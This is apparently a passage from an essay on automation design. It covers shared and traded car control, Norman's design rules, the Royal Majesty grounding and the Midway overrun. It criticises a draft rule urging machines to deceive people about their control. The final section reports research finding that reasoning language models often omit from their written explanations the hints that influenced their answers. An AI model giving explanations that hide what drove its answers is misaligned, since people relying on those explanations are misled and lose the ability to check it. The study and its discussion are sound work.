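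The three researchers had been debating the two approaches in front of students for about ten years. Abbink argues for shared control through forces on the steering wheel and pedals. He thinks the familiar problems of automation, such as inattention, fading skills and misplaced trust, come from making people take turns with it. His laboratory at Delft University of Technology built an accelerator pedal that uses the same automation as adaptive cruise control but turns its output into forces under the driver's foot. He says the pedal reduces effort, increases the distance to the car ahead and helps drivers respond faster when the automation fails. With a similar steering wheel, drivers feel where the automation is steering and can overrule it without switching it off.

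Abbink also relies on the H-Mode experiment, but he describes the failure as silent, although a sound announced it. The experiment therefore shows that loose-rein drivers can recover once they know something is wrong, but not that they would notice a silent failure.

De Winter replies that shared control has little benefit and creates problems. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road stayed an average of 7.4 cm from the centre of the lane with steering forces and 8.7 cm without them. They also drove faster with the forces, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7, although the researchers found they could prevent this by weakening the forces at high speed. If the driver tries to change lanes while the automation is steering to stay in the lane, the two push against each other. Drivers of cars already on the market trust lane-keeping systems less than adaptive cruise control, partly because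 the forces are uncomfortable.

De Winter also makes fun of the horse metaphor, pointing out that riding may be the most dangerous recreational activity. He complains that the metaphor comes with no suggestions for putting it into practice. This is unfair, because the 2003 report proposed a motorised stick and a way to take back control, and the H-Mode team built and tested such a stick.

De Winter's best evidence comes from emergencies. In another simulator study, cars had to swerve around a pedestrian, either by themselves or with the driver sharing the steering. He used the results to estimate what would happen in 1,000 such emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. Cars that steered by themselves would have 10 collisions. Cars with shared steering would have 55 if the forces were strong and 228 if they were weak, because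 the driver still has to react correctly. However, his calculation leaves out cases in which the automation does nothing, which is the kind of failure Norman worries about. In those cases, the self-steering cars had more collisions than the cars with shared steering.

Abbink wanted to leave emergency systems out of the debate. Automatic braking, for example, may step in less than a second before a collision, when a driver could no longer brake in time. De Winter accused him of excluding the best counterexample to his own argument. The disagreement matters less to a designer than it seems, because a car could share the steering in ordinary driving and take over completely just before a collision. The three researchers mention this combination, but say it needs more work to settle conflicts between the driver and the automation.

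Petermeijer, whose job was to reconcile the other two, describes a test-track study that compared both approaches with the same automation. When the car passed very close to a parked car, drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers with shared control could steer further away without switching it off, but they felt the wheel pushing against them. They still preferred shared control. Petermeijer also questions Abbink's main claim. There is little evidence that a driver whose hands are busy is paying attention, and after long use people might keep their hands on the wheel while their minds wander. This would also be a problem for Norman, since the reins are supposed to keep the rider aware of what the horse is doing.

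The paper ends by matching each method to the surroundings. Traded control suits simple, structured roads, where the car can warn the driver well in advance or bring itself to safety. Mercedes-Benz's system of the time used traded control. It drove by itself only on certain stretches of motorway, at up to 60 km/h, and gave drivers 10 seconds' notice before they had to take over, which Norman estimated was the minimum they needed. Shared control suits more complex roads, where the automation may reach its limits without warning. In the most complex traffic, such as a busy city centre, the driver would have to do everything. The paper illustrates this with a graph of hypothetical curves showing how well each method performs.

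The authors expected automation to handle more complex roads as it improved, and it has gone further than their graph suggested. They considered city streets too difficult for either method, but driverless taxis now carry passengers through several American cities. These taxis don't rely on a passenger to take over, so the choice between sharing and trading control doesn't arise. It remains for cars that still need their drivers, and the H-Mode results favour sharing control in those cars.

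## Making a machine show what it is doing and why

A rider can feel what a horse is about to do. At the end of the Berkeley lecture, Norman said people should be able to understand a machine just as easily. He thought they should always know what assumptions it is operating on, what it is doing and about to do, how close it is to being unable to continue, and what they could do instead.

A machine could simply announce all this, but Norman thought people would stop listening. He once spent about two hours in a car in Japan with a polite navigation system that hardly ever stopped talking. Nobody in the car paid attention, and he was sure they would have missed an important message. Alarms sound less often but tend to come too late. In AHRQ PSNet's *Conversation with Donald Norman, PhD*, an interview for a patient-safety website, he asked for a warning a few minutes before the danger so that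 he could prevent it. Patient Safety Solutions' newsletter item *Don Norman Does It Again!* (2007) reports that the book also extends to hospitals his old complaint that cockpits have too many alarms.

### Signals that need no manual

Norman's solution was natural interaction, and he gave several examples at Berkeley. A plane that flies too slowly can stall, meaning its wings no longer produce enough lift. Pilots don't always notice a stall coming, so the control stick vibrates to warn them. General Motors had tried a car seat that buzzed on the left, right, front or back when another car came too close on that side. Norman's own car beeped when he reversed towards an obstacle, and the beeps quickened as he got nearer.

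The seat and the beeps rely on natural mapping. The side of the seat that vibrates matches the side of the car, and faster beeps mean a shorter distance. Norman told Ergoweb that he preferred vibration and natural sounds in cars because drivers need their eyes for the road and find spoken announcements annoying.

These signals cover only part of Norman's list, because none of the sounds or vibrations he described at Berkeley conveys an assumption or an alternative. Beeps can indicate how close a car is to a wall, but it is hard to imagine a buzz that means "this cruise control assumes you are still on the highway".

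Norman's evidence was also thin. He said people who had driven the General Motors car found the seat obvious without instruction, but he gave no figures. The Delft accelerator pedal is better evidence for signals through touch, because it helped drivers respond faster when the automation failed. The vibrating stick has a worse record than Norman suggested. He said pilots respond to it automatically and know just how to deal with the problem. But in February 2009, the stick began to shake in a Colgan Air plane approaching Buffalo, New York. The captain pulled back on it when he should have pushed forward, and the plane stalled and crashed, killing 50 people. The vibration may have alerted him to a problem, but he still needed training to know how to respond.

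### Rules for designers and rules for machines

The book condenses Norman's advice into six rules for designers, which Learnlets lists in full. Norman described examples of most of them at Berkeley before he finished the book.

1. "Provide rich, complex, and natural signals." Drivers ignore the steady noise of an engine until it changes. Quieter machines take such clues away, and engineers have started putting some of the noise back.
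2. "Be predictable." Jim's cruise control broke this rule when it accelerated on the exit ramp.
3. "Provide a good conceptual model." The Toyota Prius sold in Japan could park itself. It first showed the driver a diagram of the space with a rectangle for the car, and the driver had to confirm that the rectangle was in the right place.
4. "Make the output understandable." Maneesh Agrawala, then a doctoral student at Stanford, designed driving maps that enlarge the turns and shrink the long stretches where the driver has nothing to decide.
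5. "Provide continual awareness, without annoyance." Some altimeters show the main digits of a plane's height as numbers and the smallest ones with a moving hand. A pilot can tell from a glance at the hand whether the plane is climbing or descending, and how fast.
6. "Exploit natural mapping to make interaction understandable and effective." Someone guiding a driver into a parking space holds their hands apart and brings them together as the gap closes.

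Norman wrote the afterword's rules in the voice of machines. He told Ergoweb that designers know their machines too well to notice what a user needs to be told, and that imagining the machine's side of the conversation made the rules easier to understand. *How to Talk to People* (2007), a blog post, lists five rules from a draft written early that year: keep things simple, always give people a conceptual model, give reasons, continually reassure, and offer a feeling of control. The published book has six. The new one is never to label human behavior as "error", which would have helped the engineers who blamed Jim. Norman also changed the rule about control to "Make people think they are in control".

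That rule is troubling, and Norman was franker about it in the draft. There, the machines advise each other to make people feel in control "even when they aren't", and to keep up the deception because it is useful. They describe a conceptual model as a useful fiction that makes people think they understand. They also recall that cars couldn't persuade drivers to slow down on wet roads until the cars began faking skids, which made the drivers beg them to go slower.

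Norman was at least partly joking, since the machines are condescending and readers are meant to laugh at them. But designers could easily follow the rule as written, and it contradicts the advice to provide a good conceptual model. The crew in the 1987 fuel leak also thought they were in control. A faked skid at least warns of a real danger, but a driver who knows that the car fakes skids may not believe a genuine one. The shaking control stick is also artificial, but it does not mislead pilots because it shakes only when the plane is close to a stall.

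The book also describes a way to make people more careful without deceiving them. The designers of the "Shared Space" project removed traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrian crossings from streets. Drivers there slow down because the street really is uncertain. Accidents fell by 40%, according to Patient Safety Solutions.

### The Royal Majesty

Continual reassurance can be as dangerous as a false sense of control. On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed without correcting for drift. Wind and sea slowly pushed the ship west, and at 10:25 the next evening it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was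 hurt.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that the receiver signalled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and the tiny letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. SOL meant that the receiver had no valid satellite position, and DR stood for dead reckoning. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. It could also have triggered a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

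The autopilot had a loud alarm, which sounded if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. Because the receiver was now using dead reckoning too, with the same compass and speed readings, the two positions always agreed. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check for that mark. The map on the radar screen therefore showed the ship on course all the way to the shoal.

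On earlier trips, bad GPS data had made this map jump around, which the crew called "chopping". The chopping worked like one of Norman's natural signals, though nobody had designed it for that purpose. The officers recognised it immediately and changed the autopilot's mode until the GPS recovered. But they probably also came to assume from it that a steady map meant the position was accurate.

They had other ways to find out. They plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the faulty receiver. A separate radio navigation system showed the correct position, but nobody compared the two carefully. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where he expected one, but it was probably a different buoy, well to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had. When lookouts reported unfamiliar red lights, and later blue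 and white water ahead, the second officer did nothing.

Norman's account at Berkeley was broadly right, with some slips. He said the repairs cost $7 million, but the NTSB put the damage at about $2 million and the lost revenue at $5 million. He also said the ship had been on dead reckoning for 30 hours, when it had been more than 33.

He was most interested in the position display, which gave latitude and longitude to a hundredth of a minute. A minute of latitude is one nautical mile, or 6,076 feet, so a hundredth of a minute is about 61 feet (Norman rounds this to 60). An error of 17 nautical miles is 1,700 times as large. The ship had drifted mostly west, so most of the error was in its longitude. Near Nantucket a minute of longitude is only about three-quarters of a nautical mile, so the display was wrong by roughly 22 minutes of longitude while still showing hundredths of a minute. Even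 when the equipment worked, the last digit was too precise, because the receiver was accurate only to within 100 metres, or about 330 feet.

Norman suggested removing the hundredths of a minute from the displayed position during dead reckoning, and the minutes as well after about 10 hours. He also wanted the radar map to show an area where the ship might be instead of a precise dot. The ship drifted 17 nautical miles off course in about 33.5 hours, or about half a nautical mile per hour. At that rate, the error would exceed a hundredth of a minute of latitude in just over a minute, a tenth in 12 minutes, and a whole minute in two hours. So the display should drop the hundredths at once and the tenths soon afterwards. But removing the minutes after 10 hours would be too drastic, because the error would be about five nautical miles while the display would show latitude only to the nearest 60.

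The area on the map is a better idea. The second officer had set his radar to a range of six miles. A circle that started as a dot and grew half a mile in radius every hour would have filled his screen after about 12 hours, long before his watch began. The designers couldn't know the drift in advance, so to be safe they would need to make the circle grow faster than that.

A circle that grows with the uncertainty is a natural mapping, and officers can read it without stopping work. To give them a good conceptual model, the designers could replace "DR" and "SOL" with "No satellite signal since 12:52. Position estimated from speed and heading". A second line could suggest checking the radio navigation system, which would cover the alternatives on Norman's list. The message should appear on the main console, in the same form every time the signal fails. A faint repeating tone might keep the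 officers aware of the problem without annoying them too much.

Changing the digits has another advantage. The officers testified that they hadn't seen the letters "SOL" and "DR", although they knew what the letters meant. But they copied the coordinates onto the chart every hour, so they would have had a good chance of noticing missing digits.

However, none of this would have appeared on the radar map, because the autopilot could not detect that the GPS had failed. The NTSB therefore wanted navigation systems to compare positions from independent receivers and alert the crew when they differed. It also recommended alarms that keep sounding until someone turns them off. Norman distrusted alarms, but a single persistent one an hour out of Bermuda would probably have prevented the accident.

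### The runway at Midway

In the same lecture, Norman discussed an accident from less than three months earlier. On 8 December 2005, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 landed in snow at Chicago's Midway airport, ran off the end of the runway and hit a car, killing a child. The pilots had used a laptop to work out whether they could stop in time. According to NTSB's *Runway Overrun and Collision, Southwest Airlines Flight 1248* (2007), the laptop estimated that they would have about 560 feet to spare if braking was fair and 40 feet if it was poor. Norman objected that the laptop gave its answer to the foot when many of its inputs, such as the plane's weight and the runway's condition, were guesses. He thought that if it had given a range, the pilots might have realised they couldn't stop in time.

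The NTSB found a worse problem than too many digits. The pilots had entered a wind that gave an 8-knot tailwind, and the screen showed this, but the program used 5 knots to calculate the stopping distance without telling them. Five knots was the airline's tailwind limit for landing in poor braking conditions, and the program used the limit whenever the tailwind exceeded it in those conditions. With the real tailwind, the screen would have shown in red that the plane would stop 260 feet past the end of the runway. The program also assumed that the pilots would use reverse thrust, which redirects the engines' exhaust to slow the plane. The pilots believed it didn't, so they thought they had several hundred feet more to spare than it showed. With Boeing's more cautious performance data and the real tailwind, the plane would have needed 2,070 feet more runway than it had in poor braking conditions.

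A range around the 40-foot figure would have helped only if it had been wide enough to allow for the wrong tailwind. The pilots were already worried about such a small margin. They needed to know the program's assumptions, which are the first item on Norman's list.

The display was only a contributing factor. According to the NTSB, the main cause was that the pilots were late to use reverse thrust because they were distracted by an automatic braking system neither had used before. The reversers were not fully open until 18 seconds after touchdown, compared with four to six seconds on five planes that had landed shortly before. In the NTSB's simulations, full reverse thrust from two seconds after touchdown until the plane stopped would have stopped it with 271 feet of runway left. Southwest later changed the program to show how much reverse thrust it assumed, and to give no stopping margin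 when the tailwind is over the limit.

### A book without tests

The two accidents show what can go wrong when a machine doesn't show its state, but they can't show that Norman's rules would fix the problem. Times Higher Education's reviewer pointed out that Norman calls for a "science of design" but makes much of his case through examples such as teakettles, horses and the Segway scooter. The reviewer thought the examples didn't always fit together and that readers might find principles such as "be predictable" "largely anodyne". The reviewer still praised Norman for identifying important problems and recommended the book as a good place to start.

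The complaint about "be predictable" is fair, since few designers set out to build an unpredictable machine. The rule also doesn't specify whom the machine should be predictable to. Porsche's engineers could predict exactly when the stability control would come back on, but their customers couldn't. Clark Quinn, who writes Learnlets, doubted that the rule applies to the main part of a lesson, where learners need to face problems and think about them. The rules can also conflict. Designers should provide "rich, complex" signals, while the machines' first rule is to keep things simple. Engine noise satisfies both rules, but the designer of a new kind of machine would have to test whether its signals do too.

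Norman's rules are more useful as a checklist for such tests. A designer could make the GPS fail in a ship simulator and measure how long officers take to notice when the display signals the failure with the original letters, missing digits or a growing circle. Norman reported no such experiment in the lecture. The nearest thing to a user test he mentioned to Ergoweb was that a friend's autistic child, looking online for help in dealing with people, came across the machines' rules and found them valuable.

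### When a machine gives its reasons

In 2007, it was hard to build a machine that could "give reasons." Language models can now generate fluent explanations of their answers, and many produce written reasoning before they answer. This text could convey the assumptions and alternatives that a buzzing seat can't, if it matches the process that produced the answer.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned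 it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to be brief.

Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. The hints were also artificial, and the questions were simple enough for a model to answer without writing out its reasoning. Still, a person who read only the explanation would usually not have known that the hint had mattered. Anyone convinced by it would have been in much the same position as the pilots at Midway, whose screen showed a tailwind of 8 knots beside a result calculated with 5.

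A stated reason therefore needs checking, and people can check it as the researchers did, by changing one input and seeing what happens to the answer. With braking set to poor, the Midway pilots could have entered a 5-knot tailwind and then an 8-knot one. The laptop would have given them 40 feet both times, a sign that its calculation left out part of the wind. Designers can make this check easy by letting people change an assumption and see the new result beside the old one.
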